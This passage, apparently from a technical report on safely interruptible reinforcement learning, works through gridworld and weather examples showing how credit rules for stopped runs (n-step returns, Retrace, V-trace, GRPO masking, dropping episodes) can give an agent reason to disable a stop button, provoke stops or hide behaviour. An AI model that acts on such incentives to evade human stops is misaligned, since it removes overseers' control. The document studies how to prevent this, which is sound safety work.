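The value can also be out of date. To keep training stable, DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network, computes its targets with an older copy of the network that it refreshes only at intervals (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*). If the old copy values the gate at V_old, the current estimate moves towards 5 + V_old/2 until the next refresh. Starting from 0, with enough updates in each interval, the estimate reaches 5, then 7.5, 8.75 and 9.375, so Direct overtakes Disable in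 the fourth interval. When 99% of runs meet a stop, each interval removes only 1% of the remaining error, and Direct takes 230 intervals to overtake. An old copy therefore does little harm if stops are fairly rare, but it can prolong the incentive to disable the button when they are common.

### What an error in the estimate does

Suppose the estimate at the gate is wrong by e, so that a stopped run gets credit for 10 + e while completed runs still earn 10. Direct is then worth 10 + e/2, which is less than Disable's 9 if e is below −2. If e is positive, the agent can gain by provoking a stop. An action that guarantees a stop but loses c in reward is worth 10 + e − c, which is more than Direct when e/2 is greater than c. For example, the agent might spill something or drive erratically so that someone presses the button.

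For other stop probabilities, Disable wins when e is below −1/p, and provoking a stop wins when e is above c/(1 − p).

| Direct runs that meet a stop | Disable wins if e is below | Provoking a stop wins if e is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −100 | 1.01c |
| 50% | −2 | 2c |
| 90% | −1.11 | 10c |

When stops are rare, even a large error in the estimated return hardly changes the value of Direct, so the agent has little reason to disable the button. But the value of an action that forces a stop includes the entire error. Rarer stops therefore make it safer to underestimate the return, which can lead the agent to disable the button, and riskier to overestimate it, which can lead the agent to force a stop.

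These thresholds apply when the learner credits completed runs with their actual returns. If it credits every arrival at the gate with the same estimate, Direct is worth 10 + e and a provoked stop is worth 10 + e − c. Both values include the same error, so provoking a stop is never better than Direct. Disable still has the highest value if e is below −1, because its value of 9 doesn't depend on the estimate.

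Q-learning tends to make e positive because it values a state at the highest of several estimates, and the highest is often one that happens to be too high. Suppose two actions at the gate are both worth 10 and the learner estimates them at 9 and 11. The estimates are right on average, but the learner fills in 11, so e = 1. If half the runs meet a stop, the learner gains by provoking one whenever doing so reduces its reward by less than 0.5.

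Van Hasselt and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose m actions have the same true value, and their estimates average out to that value with a mean squared error of C. The highest estimate is then too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)), which is 1 in the example, whatever the source of the errors. In tests on Atari games, DQN's estimates were consistently higher than the returns its policies earned, and in some games much higher. In two extreme cases, scores fell when the overestimation began.

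An error of the same size in every value estimate need not harm the policy, because it leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. Bootstrapping at stops can change the ranking, because the error affects stopped runs while completed runs may end in real rewards.

Their remedy, Double DQN, uses one network to choose the best action and the older copy to supply its value, so that the same chance overestimate is less likely to affect both. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes this as only a partial fix. *Regularized Q-learning through Robust Averaging* (2024) explains that the original Double Q-learning, which keeps two separate sets of estimates, tends to underestimate values instead. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) takes the lowest of several estimates for each action, then chooses the action with the highest result, and adjusts the bias by changing the number of estimates.

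For ordinary tasks, a designer can choose whichever bias in the estimated return gives the best score. With a stop button, overestimating the missing return favours provoking stops, and underestimating it favours preventing them. Preventing stops is usually worse because people lose control of the agent, but provoking them is also unsafe if the easiest way to get stopped is to do something dangerous.

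Accurate estimates require data from beyond the stop. Pardo and colleagues say that their method needs reliable predictions, and they recommend varying the starting state when short episodes would leave parts of the environment unexplored. In the gate example, a designer could start some runs just past the gate, if that's safe, so that the learner sees the reward there without anyone ignoring a stop request. Methods that train a policy from value estimates also depend on accurate predictions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that their one-step estimates are biased if the value function is wrong. It also describes GRPO, a method for language models that has no value function and so no estimate with which to fill in the missing return.

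### Running the rest instead of predicting it

If the environment is software, a designer may not need to estimate the missing return. When a stop arrives, the system saves a snapshot that includes the state of every program, the agent's memory and the random number generator. The real run stops as requested. Later, the system restores the snapshot in isolation, lets the agent finish without the stop and credits the original run with the result. In the gate example, the restored run earns 10, so Direct is worth 10 even if every real run is stopped.

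The snapshot also keeps any hidden fault, so the restored run gives the episode-level value instead of the average for its state. The designer still has to choose whether to restore the moment before or after the press, and the choice has the same consequences for the alarm described earlier.

Restoring an interrupted run and letting it finish works best for self-contained tasks, such as writing code in an isolated copy of a computer. If the agent was emailing a customer, the restored run needs something to play the customer, and the reward will be only as realistic as that replacement. The restored agent also continues the behavior that someone decided to stop. If it was attacking a server, the restored run has to take place without access to the real network, which may change the agent's reward.

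Each stop also requires as much computation as the rest of the run. A designer can reduce this by running only k more steps and then using the value estimate to fill in the rest of the return. Discounting reduces the effect of an error of size e in that estimate to γᵏe, so with γ = 0.99, 100 extra steps reduce it to about 37% of e. Without discounting, the extra steps help only if the later state is easier to value.

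A physical robot can't continue its task while an operator is moving it, so Riedl and Harrison have the agent continue in a simulation. Pressing their button puts the robot under remote control and switches the agent to sensor data from a simulation of its surroundings, where its commands move a simulated body. The agent keeps learning from the simulated reward while the operator moves the real robot out of danger.

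Riedl and Harrison chose simulation partly because it is hard to calculate the right compensating reward for a stop and credit it to the right states. But simulation errors have similar effects to a compensating reward of the wrong size. If the task is harder in simulation than in reality, the agent may associate the button with lower reward. If it's easier, they warn that the agent may learn to get itself stopped to enter the simulation. In the gate example, a simulation that gives a reward of 10 + e after a stop produces exactly the same values for Direct and Provoke as a wrong estimate.

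When the operator releases the real robot, it may be far from where the simulated one was. If the agent simply switches back, it loses reward on the return journey and can learn to blame the stop. Riedl and Harrison therefore hand over in two phases:

1. A copy of the agent with a frozen policy drives the real robot back to work, while the original continues to learn in the simulation.
2. When the real robot reaches a state with the highest reward the agent has ever received, the simulation ends, and the real robot takes over the learned values and resumes learning.

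When this was tested in the grid over 10,000 training trials, the agent never learned to disable the button. It recorded 9,967 points per trial, the same as an agent that nobody ever stopped, even though the real robot spent 263 of the 1,000 steps under remote control or on its way back.

Without the two-phase handover, the agent recorded 9,758 points. It didn't learn to disable the button either, but this is weak evidence that the incentive was gone. Disabling the button would have gained it 187 points, since an agent trained with ordinary stops had earned 9,945 that way in the same grid. It probably didn't find the detour. When Riedl and Harrison moved the button by one cell and removed the penalty for steps away from the target, the agent without the handover disabled the button every time, while the agent with the handover still left it alone.

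Riedl and Harrison acknowledge that the grid was an easy case. The simulation matched the real world perfectly, there was only one source of reward, and the agent could easily find its way back to it. They have no proof that the method works in general. The handover also needs a policy that can already bring the robot back, so it may fail if people have to stop the robot early in training, when stops are most likely to be necessary. The method also assumes that the agent can't inspect or change the code that switches its sensors to the simulation. They say that no safety guarantee is possible for an agent that can.

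## Multi-step returns and policy gradients

Most of the value targets so far use the reward from only one step. Many algorithms instead add up the rewards from several logged steps before using a value estimate, because a distant reward then affects earlier actions after fewer updates. With these longer returns, an algorithm that is called off-policy can still learn to disable the stop button.

### How a longer return brings the stop back

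The n-step return for the action at step t is

rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿ maxₐ Q(sₜ₊ₙ, a)

Only the last term is an estimate. The others are the logged rewards of whatever actions took place, including forced ones.

In the version of the gate example where the actions at the gate are Go and Wait, one-step Q-learning values Direct at 10. Two-step Q-learning credits Direct with 10 if the run continues and 0 if a stop forces Wait, an average of 5. Disable is worth 9, so the two-step agent disables the button. Leike and colleagues avoided this problem by limiting Rainbow to one-step returns.

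Other algorithms blend returns of different lengths, using a parameter λ between 0 and 1 that gives longer returns more weight as it rises. A run through the gate has only two steps, so Direct's value is

(1 − λ) · 10 + λ · 5 = 10 − 5λ

which is below 9 for any λ above 0.2. If a fraction p of runs meet a stop, Direct is worth 10 − 10pλ. With λ = 0.9, Disable has the higher value as soon as stops affect more than about 11% of runs.

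### Cutting the return at the override

A corrected return limits how much each later step can affect the credit for an earlier action. Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2016), in *Safe and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, write several such methods in one form. The target for the first action is its current estimate plus a series of corrections,

Q(s₀, a₀) + δ₀ + γ c₁ δ₁ + γ² c₁ c₂ δ₂ + …

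where

δₜ = rₜ + γ Σₐ π(a | sₜ₊₁) Q(sₜ₊₁, a) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)

Each δ compares what happened at one step with what the learner expected from the executed action. The factors c, called traces, are multiplied together, so a trace of 0 removes its own step and every later one from the credit for the first action.

The methods differ in how they set the trace. Let π(a | s) be the probability that the agent's policy chooses action a in state s, and let μ(a | s) be the probability that a takes place after accounting for stops. The last two columns assume that the agent always chooses Go at the gate and that a stop forces Wait half the time.

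| Method | Trace for action a | Go | Forced Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | π(a \| s) / μ(a \| s) | 2 | 0 |
| Retrace | λ times that ratio, with the ratio capped at 1 | λ | 0 |
| Tree-backup | λ π(a \| s) | λ | 0 |
| Watkins's Q(λ) | λ if a has the highest estimate, otherwise 0 | λ | 0 |
| Q(λ) with reward corrections | λ | λ | λ |

Retrace is the method that Munos and colleagues introduced. In a stopped run, the forced Wait has a ratio of 0 because the policy would never choose it. Only δ₀ remains, and the target for Direct becomes

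Q(start, Direct) + [ 0 + V(gate) − Q(start, Direct) ] = V(gate)

If a run is interrupted, the target ends with the policy's own value at that step, which is 10. In a run that continues, the target is V(gate) + λ(10 − Q(gate, Go)), which is also 10 once the estimate for Go is correct. Direct is therefore worth 10 for any λ.

The learner would fill in this same number if the software recorded the stop as a truncation. The cut also works when a stop overrides the agent for a few steps and the agent then regains control. Rewards after the override no longer affect the credit for Direct, but they still train the estimates for the states where the agent received them.

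Importance sampling also reaches the right average, by counting runs that get through the gate double to make up for the ones that met a stop. But the weights multiply along the run, so if the agent has to pass ten such gates, one run in 1,024 gets through them all and counts 1,024 times. Munos and colleagues show that the total variance stays finite over a long run only if the variance of a single ratio is below 1/γ². At the gate that variance is p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of a stop, so with γ close to 1 the method becomes unusable once slightly more than half the runs meet a stop. Retrace's cap prevents this without changing the values the learner converges to. Munos and colleagues prove that any trace between 0 and π/μ gives the value of the policy, whatever policy produced the data.

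*Q(λ) with Off-Policy Corrections* (Harutyunyan, Bellemare and colleagues, 2016) describes the last method in the table, which never cuts the later steps and corrects their rewards instead. At the gate, a forced Wait adds λ(0 − Q(gate, Wait)) to the target for Direct. Once the learner's estimate of Q(gate, Wait) reaches 0, this term is also 0, and the stop no longer reduces the credit for Direct.

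The proof, however, covers only small values of λ. For learning the best policy, it requires λ to be below (1 − γ)/(2γ), or about 0.005 when γ is 0.99, which makes the method almost identical to one-step Q-learning. For a fixed policy, the limit on λ depends on how far μ is from π, and that distance grows as the stop becomes more reliable. These limits are sufficient but not necessary for convergence, and the gate example is short enough to converge for any λ.

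### The cost of cutting

Watkins's Q(λ) (1989) needs no probabilities because it cuts the return at the first action that doesn't have the highest estimate. *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still applies this cut, to a neural network that explores at random. Watkins designed the rule for exploration, but it also cuts the return at a forced action unless that action has the highest estimate.

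Cutting the trace at every exploratory action can slow learning considerably. *Reconciling λ-Returns with Experience Replay* (2018) found that Watkins's rule did markedly worse on six Atari games than Peng's Q(λ), which makes no correction. The paper concludes that for these games, carrying credit over long stretches mattered more than removing the bias. *Improving the Efficiency of Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning by Accounting for Past Decisions* (2021) adds that once the learner has cut a trace, nothing later in the run can restore it.

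These results give designers a good reason to skip the correction on ordinary tasks. Nobody overrides the agent in Atari games, so skipping it only adds some bias from the agent's own exploration. When the agent has a stop button, skipping the correction can restore the whole incentive to disable the button. Retrace loses less by cutting returns, since it keeps the full return wherever the agent acted according to its policy. Munos and colleagues tested it on 60 Atari games. Retrace scored best on 30 and Tree-backup on 15, and both were far ahead of one-step Q-learning early in training.

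Their convergence proof for learning the best policy from sampled runs includes a technical condition that a stop button may break. They show that the condition holds if the data policy takes the highest-valued action with the same probability in every state. A stop that works only at the gate lowers that probability only there. The proof for averaged updates doesn't need the technical condition, so the problem may lie in the proof rather than the method. Still, the guarantee for interrupted Q-learning with one-step targets is more secure.

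### Which probability the log contains

Retrace needs the probability that the executed action took place, and ordinary software doesn't record it. The consequences are clearest in V-trace, a related method that learns state values instead of action values. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, developed it for a system in which many machines gather data with slightly outdated copies of the policy. For a single step, the V-trace target is

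V(s) + ρ [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

where ρ is the ratio π(a | s)/μ(a | s), capped at some chosen maximum. Later steps enter through traces similar to those of Retrace.

If the agent would never choose Wait, ρ is 0 in a stopped run, and the estimate for the gate doesn't change. Runs that continue move the estimate towards 10. But a neural network usually gives every action some probability. Suppose the agent chooses Wait 5% of the time at the gate, so the policy is worth 9.5 there without stops.

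In IMPALA, each machine logs the probabilities from its own copy of the policy. If a stop forces Wait, the machine therefore logs the 5% that its copy gives Wait. The learner's copy also gives 5% if it hasn't changed since, so the ratio is 1, as if nobody had intervened. V-trace then becomes an ordinary on-policy return, and with half the runs stopped, the value of the gate falls to 4.75. The same error matters less with action values because the reward of 0 goes to the entry for Wait. State values have no separate entry for Wait, so the 0 lowers the value of the gate.

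The correct probability of Wait is 52.5%, since half the runs meet a stop and the agent chooses Wait in 5% of the rest. Using this probability lowers the ratio to about 0.1, but the cap on ρ causes another error. Espeholt and colleagues prove that with a cap, V-trace learns the value of a policy between the agent's own and the one that produced the data. With a cap of 1, the learned value of the gate is 9.05 if half the runs meet a stop and 6.55 if 90% do, so in the second case the agent again prefers Disable. A cap of 10 would restore the correct value of 9.5, but it would let some runs count ten times as much.

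The designer can avoid all of this by logging which steps were overridden, then setting ρ and the trace to 0 at those steps and to their usual on-policy values elsewhere. The remaining steps are an ordinary sample of the agent's choices, so the value of the gate converges to 9.5 however common the stops are, as long as some runs continue. No run needs extra weight, and the learner can keep the long returns that Watkins's rule would cut at each exploratory action. The method assumes that stops are independent of the action the agent was about to take and of anything hidden that affects its reward.

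### Leaving the forced step out of a policy gradient

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether they can easily be made safely interruptible. In the common case, a neural network gives each action a score, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. After a run, the algorithm changes the network's weights in the direction

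Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The gradient ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change that makes the action more likely. The advantage Aₜ is the return that followed the action minus a baseline, such as the average return. Actions that did better than the baseline become more likely, and the others less likely.

The logarithm appears because the probability of a whole run is a product of factors from the environment and the policy, and taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum. Only the policy's terms depend on the weights, so only they remain in the gradient. When a stop forces an action, the probability of that action depends on the stop and the interruption policy, not on the weights, so the correct gradient term for that step is zero.

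Leaving the term in trains the agent on choices it didn't make. In the last example, where the agent chooses Wait 5% of the time and stops force Wait in half the runs, about 95% of the logged Waits come from stops. If being stopped led to a trip to the charging station and a return above the baseline, the agent would learn to wait at the gate even when nothing stops it.

Removing the forced step doesn't repair the credit for earlier actions. The term for Direct is still in the sum, and its advantage still uses a return of 0 for each stopped run. If the agent chooses Direct with probability q, the average change to Direct's logit is

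q(1 − q) · (value of Direct − value of Disable)

With q = ½, the average change is ¼ · (5 − 9) = −1, whether or not the algorithm skips the forced Wait, so training makes Disable more likely. If Direct had its do-objective value of 10, the average change would be +0.25.

### The repair with a critic

In an actor-critic method, the value estimate, called the critic, can supply the missing part of the return when the algorithm updates the policy, called the actor. Espeholt and colleagues update the actor in the direction

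ρₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · [ rₜ + γ vₜ₊₁ − V(sₜ) ]

where vₜ₊₁ is the V-trace target for the next state. Applied to a stop, the update works like this:

1. The log marks the step at which the stop took effect.
2. The algorithm sets ρ to 0 at that step, which removes the forced action from the actor's update.
3. It also sets the trace to 0 there, so the V-trace target for the gate is just the critic's current estimate, 10.
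4. The term for Direct uses this target in place of the return that the stop cut off.

If the agent chooses Direct and Disable equally often and always chooses Go at the gate, the critic's value for the start is 9.5. Direct then has an advantage of 10 − 9.5 = 0.5 in every run, stopped or not, and Disable has an advantage of −0.5, so training favours Direct.

Both parts of the repair are necessary. PPO usually computes advantages by summing the critic's errors over later steps, with weights that shrink by a factor of γλ per step. Suppose the critic is correct but the sum continues through the forced Wait. In a stopped run, the error at that step is 0 − 10 = −10, so Direct's advantage is 0.5 − 10λ. Averaged over stopped and completed runs, it is 0.5 − 5λ, which is lower than Disable's −0.5 when λ is above 0.2. This is the same threshold as for uncorrected returns, even though the critic is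 correct.

The repair doesn't fully settle the question that Orseau and Armstrong left open. Espeholt and colleagues prove that the value estimates converge, but not that the actor ends up with the best policy for a world without stops. Stops still change the mix of states in the data, which can skew a network that shares weights between states. The repair also requires a method with separate terms for separate steps. Evolution strategies compare only whole returns, so the designer can't leave out a forced step and would have to correct the return itself.

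### Groups of rollouts without a critic

Many pipelines for training language models do not use a critic. GRPO, for example, has the model attempt the same task several times and uses the average reward of these attempts, called rollouts, as the baseline. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus that average, usually divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a policy that chooses each action half the time produces a group of four rollouts in the gate example. One Direct run is stopped and earns 0, the other finishes and earns 10, and the two Disable runs earn 9 each. The mean is 28/4 = 7, so the advantages are −7 and 3 for the Direct runs and 2 for each Disable run.

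At equal probabilities, a Direct run changes Direct's logit by half its advantage, and a Disable run changes it by minus half its advantage. The sum is

½ · (−7) + ½ · 3 − ½ · 2 − ½ · 2 = −4

so this group makes Direct less likely. A designer could treat the stopped rollout in three other ways.

| Treatment of the stopped rollout | Group mean | Change to Direct's logit | After dividing by the standard deviation |
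|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as 0 | 7 | −4 | −0.98 |
| Mask it, but keep its 0 in the mean | 7 | −0.5 | −0.12 |
| Drop it before computing the mean | 9.33 | +0.67 | +1.41 |
| Fill in the missing 10 | 9.5 | +1 | +2 |

Masking the stopped rollout, so that it contributes nothing to the update, removes the largest error but still favours Disable. The stopped run's 0 lowers the mean, so the other three runs all look better than average. The finished Direct run has an advantage of 3 and each of the two Disable runs has 2, so together the Disable runs outweigh the only unmasked Direct run.

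Masking a rollout has the same effect as giving it a reward equal to the baseline. If the stopped run's 0 stays in the group mean, the rule in effect credits that run with the mean, 7, so Direct is worth ½ · 10 + ½ · 7 = 8.5, less than Disable. This credit falls as Direct becomes more common, because more stopped runs enter the mean. Without the division by the standard deviation, the two actions are worth the same when the group mean is 8 on average, and training settles on a policy that disables the button three-quarters of the time.

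Dropping the interrupted rollout has the same effect as crediting it with the mean return of the others, here 9.33. In this example, that mean always lies between 9 and 10 if at least one run finishes, so Direct comes out ahead. But the mean reflects the task as a whole rather than the point at which the stop came, and this can protect bad behaviour. If an action always provokes a stop, the algorithm drops every rollout that includes it. The advantages of the remaining rollouts add up to zero, so the logit for that action doesn't move, and the agent never learns that provoking a stop wastes reward. Dropping can also mislead the learner when overseers stop runs for a reason.

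Filling in the 10 gives the right result, but without a critic, the system needs another way to estimate it. It could finish the run from a snapshot or average the rewards of other rollouts that went through the same state. In the example, the 10 comes from the Direct run that finished. Long language-model rollouts rarely pass through exactly the same state, so the system would probably have to start several continuations from a snapshot taken before the stop.

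GRPO multiplies each term by a probability ratio, but this ratio can't replace a cut. It compares the updated policy with the policy that generated the rollout, and neither policy includes the stop. The ratio starts at 1 for forced text, just as it does for text the model chose.

### How current pipelines treat cut-off rollouts

Published pipelines for language models have a closely related problem when an answer reaches the maximum length. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and its university partners, starts from a common default in which a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns −1. This penalises truncated answers even if their reasoning was sound up to the cut. The paper tries two changes.

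The first, overlong filtering, masks truncated answers. Adding it to plain GRPO raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 30% to 36%. The paper's description of the filter doesn't specify whether a truncated answer's reward still counts towards the group mean. In the gate example, training favours a different action depending on whether that reward counts.

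The second change is a gradual penalty for length. The designers wanted the model to avoid the length limit, so they restored some of the pressure that the filter had removed. Answers of up to 16,384 tokens (short pieces of text) have no penalty, which then grows linearly to −1 at 20,480 tokens. With one other change already in place, adding this penalty raised the score from 38% to 41%.

Later tests of the filter disagree, and the length limit seems to explain part of the difference:

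- *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) trained a model on mathematics in stages with rising limits. Filtering helped at 8,000 tokens, where penalising truncated answers added a lot of noise. At 32,000 tokens, the model did better without it and also wrote shorter answers.
- *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques, likewise found a substantial benefit at 8,000 tokens. With higher limits, the filter mostly removed unproductive answers. Some of these repeated themselves and never came to an end.
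- *VL Norm* (2025) tested the filter on a number puzzle with a 3-billion-parameter model. It didn't help, and it produced the longest answers of all the methods compared, probably because masked answers carry no penalty.

The longer answers in *VL Norm* fit the analysis of the gate example and are what one would expect if masking removes the reason to avoid a cut-off. However, the paper tested one small model on this puzzle and offers the missing penalty only as a likely cause. Removing the reason to avoid a cut-off is the purpose of the credit rule for a stop button, though it is a nuisance for a length limit.

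Length limits differ from human stops in how a model can avoid them. It can avoid a length limit just by writing less, but a person may stop an agent because of what it is doing, and the agent could avoid that stop by hiding the behaviour or disabling the stop button. These experiments also used mathematics, code and puzzles, so they are weak evidence about agents that work for hours with tools and people.

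The two cases are easy to confuse in software. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* implements the filter by checking for the marker that ends a complete answer. An answer that a person interrupts also lacks this marker, so the filter would mask it too. Without the filter, DAPO's basic reward would give the interrupted run −1 because it contains no correct answer, and the agent would have an incentive to avoid being stopped.

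It is unclear whether any published pipeline handles human stop requests separately from other cut-offs. A pipeline that did so would have to log why each rollout ended. A designer could then penalise answers that run too long, and fill in the missing return only for answers that a person stopped.

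## When the stop carries information

At the gate, stops happen at random, so the learner can use the finished runs to estimate what the stopped runs would have earned. People more often stop an agent because something looks wrong. In that case, a learner that judges the stopped runs by the finished ones will overestimate their reward.

### The weather example

An agent chooses between two actions, Direct and Detour. Direct is equally likely to meet fair or foul weather, and an uninterrupted run earns 10 in fair weather and 4 in foul. The overseer stops 80% of the runs in foul weather and none of those in fair weather. Detour avoids the weather and always earns 8. There is no discounting.

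If an intervention removes the effect of the stop, Direct is worth ½ · 10 + ½ · 4 = 7, so Detour is the right choice. On average, the log of 100 Direct runs contains 50 fair runs that earned 10, 10 foul runs that earned 4, and 40 stopped runs. The credit rules give three different values for Direct from these 100 runs.

| Credit rule | Calculation for Direct | Direct | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
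| Count a stop as 0 | (50 · 10 + 10 · 4 + 40 · 0) / 100 | 5.4 | Detour |
| Drop stopped episodes | (50 · 10 + 10 · 4) / 60 | 9 | Direct |
| Bootstrap, weather in the state | ½ · 10 + ½ · 4 | 7 | Detour |
| Bootstrap, weather not in the state | V = 0.6 · 9 + 0.4 · V | 9 | Direct |
| Weight each finished run | (50 · 1 · 10 + 10 · 5 · 4) / (50 · 1 + 10 · 5) | 7 | Detour |

The value that bootstrapping fills in depends on whether the state records the weather. If it does, the learner has a separate estimate for foul weather, which converges to 4, the solution of V = 0.2 · 4 + 0.8 · V. If it doesn't, one estimate covers both kinds of weather, and the learner fills in 9 for stopped runs that would have earned 4.

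The last rule weights each finished run by the inverse of its chance of not being stopped. A fair run always finishes, so it counts once. A foul run finishes one time in five, so it counts five times to make up for the four that the overseer stopped.

Counting a stop as 0 favours Detour here, but for the wrong reason. If Detour earned only 6, Direct would be the right choice, but this rule would still favour Detour because nobody stops the agent on that route. If there were no detour and the agent could disable the button for a reward penalty of 1, the rule would favour disabling it and going direct, because that would earn 6, more than the 5.4 credited to Direct.

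Dropping stopped episodes goes wrong in the other direction, and a more watchful overseer makes the error larger. If the overseer stops a fraction s of the foul runs, the finished runs average

(10 + 4(1 − s)) / (2 − s)

This is 7 when s is 0, 8 when s is ½ and 10 when s is 1. Direct therefore looks better than Detour when the overseer catches more than half of the foul runs. In general, the error is the covariance between the return a run would have without stops and whether the run finishes, divided by the share of runs that finish. Here that is 1.2/0.6 = 2. At the gate the covariance is zero, so the error is also zero.

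Q-learning has the same weakness when the stop forces a Wait. If the state leaves out the weather, the estimate for Go averages the 60 runs in which Go took place, and Direct is worth 9 again. Orseau and Armstrong's proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that rewards, next states and interruptions depend only on the current state, which the agent observes.

### Two worlds with the same log

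Without a record of the weather, no credit rule could reliably get this right, because two different worlds can produce the same log. In a second world, the weather is fair five times out of six and the overseer stops 40% of Direct runs at random. Of 100 Direct runs, 60 finish, of which 50 earn 10 and 10 earn 4. The log is the same as before, but Direct is now worth 9 and is the right choice.

The log does limit what Direct could be worth. If returns always lie between 0 and 10, the 40 stopped runs would have earned between 0 and 400 in total. That puts Direct's value between 5.4 and 9.4, a range that includes Detour's 8.

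Logged data identify the value under the do-objective, meaning that they fix a single answer, under two main conditions:

1. The recorded state includes whatever moved the overseer to stop the run, as far as it also affects later reward. Among runs in the same state, a stop then gives no further information about the return.
2. The overseer sometimes lets every kind of run finish.

*Causal Inference* (2024), a textbook on estimating effects from data, calls these conditions exchangeability and positivity and adds a third, consistency. Here, consistency means that an uninterrupted run earned what it would have earned under the intervention. An alarm that sounds at each press violates consistency for the no-effect objective, because uninterrupted runs never include the alarm.

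Exchangeability depends on what the log records, which can include things the agent doesn't see when it acts. If a weather station saved its readings, the designer can use them to compute weights or value estimates for an agent that has no weather sensor. The overseer could also note a reason for each stop, but the designer needs to know the conditions of finished runs too, in order to identify the ones in foul weather and give them a weight of 5.

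Partial records remove only part of the error. Suppose a weather sensor is right 90% of the time. Among runs that finish, those it labels foul then average 6.14 and those it labels fair average 9.87. Each label covers half of all runs, so the corrected value of Direct is about 8.01. This correction removes half of the error, but training still slightly favours Direct.

### Patients who leave a study

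Medical researchers face the same problem when a patient leaves a study early. They call the record censored because they know the patient survived until then but not what happened afterwards.

In an example from *Causal Inference*, 90% of participants survive the first of two periods. A random half of the survivors then leave the study, and 90% of those who remain survive the second period. The study therefore observes 0.9 · 0.5 · 0.9 = 40.5% of the original group surviving to the end, but 81% would have survived if nobody had left. Taking 40.5% as the survival rate treats everyone who left as dead, just as ordinary software treats a stopped run as worth nothing.

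Dropping the people who left also gives the wrong survival rate, about 74% instead of 81%. Out of 1,000 people, 100 die in the first period, 450 leave, 45 die in the second period and 405 survive. Without the 450, the survival rate is 405/550. This is too low even though people left at random, because those who died early never had a chance to leave. *On the estimation of inverse-probability-of-censoring weights* describes the same bias: excluding censored people leaves too many with short survival times. Similarly, an agent's run that crashes at step 5 can't be stopped at step 50. If bad runs tend to end early, dropping stopped episodes makes the agent look worse than it is, even when the stops are random.

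Weighting corrects this. Each person who stayed had a ½ chance of staying, so they count twice, and 2 · 405 = 810 of 1,000 survive. Statisticians call this inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting. For a longer record, the weight is a product,

W = 1/(1 − p₁) · 1/(1 − p₂) · … · 1/(1 − pₜ)

where pₖ is the estimated chance of leaving at step k, given everything recorded by then.

The chances have to reflect why people leave. *Informative Censoring* illustrates the method with 100 hospital patients with COVID-19, 80 of whom go home before day 30. Counting each of the remaining 20 five times brings the total back to 100, but that single weight alone would not restore the mix of patients, since patients usually go home because they are recovering. Likewise, if every finished Direct run had a weight of 1/0.6, the inverse of the overall chance of finishing, Direct would still be worth 9.

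Robins and Finkelstein (2000) used these weights in *Correcting for Noncompliance and Dependent Censoring in an AIDS Clinical Trial*, because many patients had switched or stopped treatment. They treated each patient as censored at the first change and weighted the remaining patients using data on how the patients' health had developed. They found evidence that the drug bactrim improved survival.

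James Robins had earlier developed another correction, the g-formula, for studies of workplace hazards. Workers in poor health tend to leave their jobs, which also ends their exposure. The healthiest workers stay longest, so lengthy exposure can look harmless. *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies* applies his approach to copper smelter workers exposed to arsenic. It finds that arsenic raised mortality overall and from lung cancer, effects that standard methods missed.

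In its simplest form, the g-formula averages the outcome within each group of similar cases, then combines these averages according to how common each group was before anyone left:

Σₗ E[ G | L = l, finished ] · P(L = l)

With the weather as L, this is 10 · ½ + 4 · ½ = 7. Bootstrapping does the same calculation one step at a time when the state includes the weather. The value estimate for each state serves as the group average, and the logged transitions into that state determine its frequency.

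Medical trials also show how these corrections behave when the records are incomplete. In a per-protocol analysis, researchers discard the data of patients who depart from their assigned treatment. Xuan, Mt-Isa and colleagues (2024), in *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis*, simulated trials in which patients' health affected whether they departed. Weighting did better than per-protocol analysis in most scenarios, whichever combination of health measurements it used. The exception was an unusual case in which two sources of bias canceled in the per-protocol analysis, so correcting for one made the result worse. Recording some of an overseer's reasons is therefore likely to help, but isn't guaranteed to. Xuan and colleagues point out that no statistical test can establish that the records include every relevant cause.

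*Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) studies dropout in reinforcement learning. Its main setting is monotone missingness, in which everything after the first missing observation is missing too, as happens when a stop ends the episode. Its appendix also discusses data that resume after a gap, as they would when an overseer takes control for a few steps and then hands it back.

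### When nearly every bad run meets a stop

The weights give the right answer on average, but the estimate becomes noisier as the overseer becomes more thorough. Let k be the chance that a foul run finishes, so that each finished foul run has a weight of 1/k. For a large number n of Direct runs, the variance of the weighted average is approximately

(1/n) · [ ½ · 9 + (k/2) · (1/k²) · 9 ] = (9/2n) · (1 + 1/k)

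The 9 is the squared distance from each return, 10 or 4, to the mean of 7. Finished foul runs make up k/2 of all runs, and each has a squared weight of 1/k². As k shrinks, the squared weight grows faster than their share of runs falls.

Direct and Detour differ by 1, so a learner needs a standard error of around 0.5 to have a reasonable chance of ranking them correctly.

| Foul runs that meet a stop | Weight of a finished foul run | Direct runs needed |
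|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 36 |
| 80% | 5 | 108 |
| 99% | 100 | 1,818 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 18,018 |

An estimate from a small log can also be wrong without looking noisy. If 99% of foul runs are stopped, there is a 61% chance that 100 Direct runs include no finished foul run. In that case, every finished run earned 10, so the weighted average is exactly 10.

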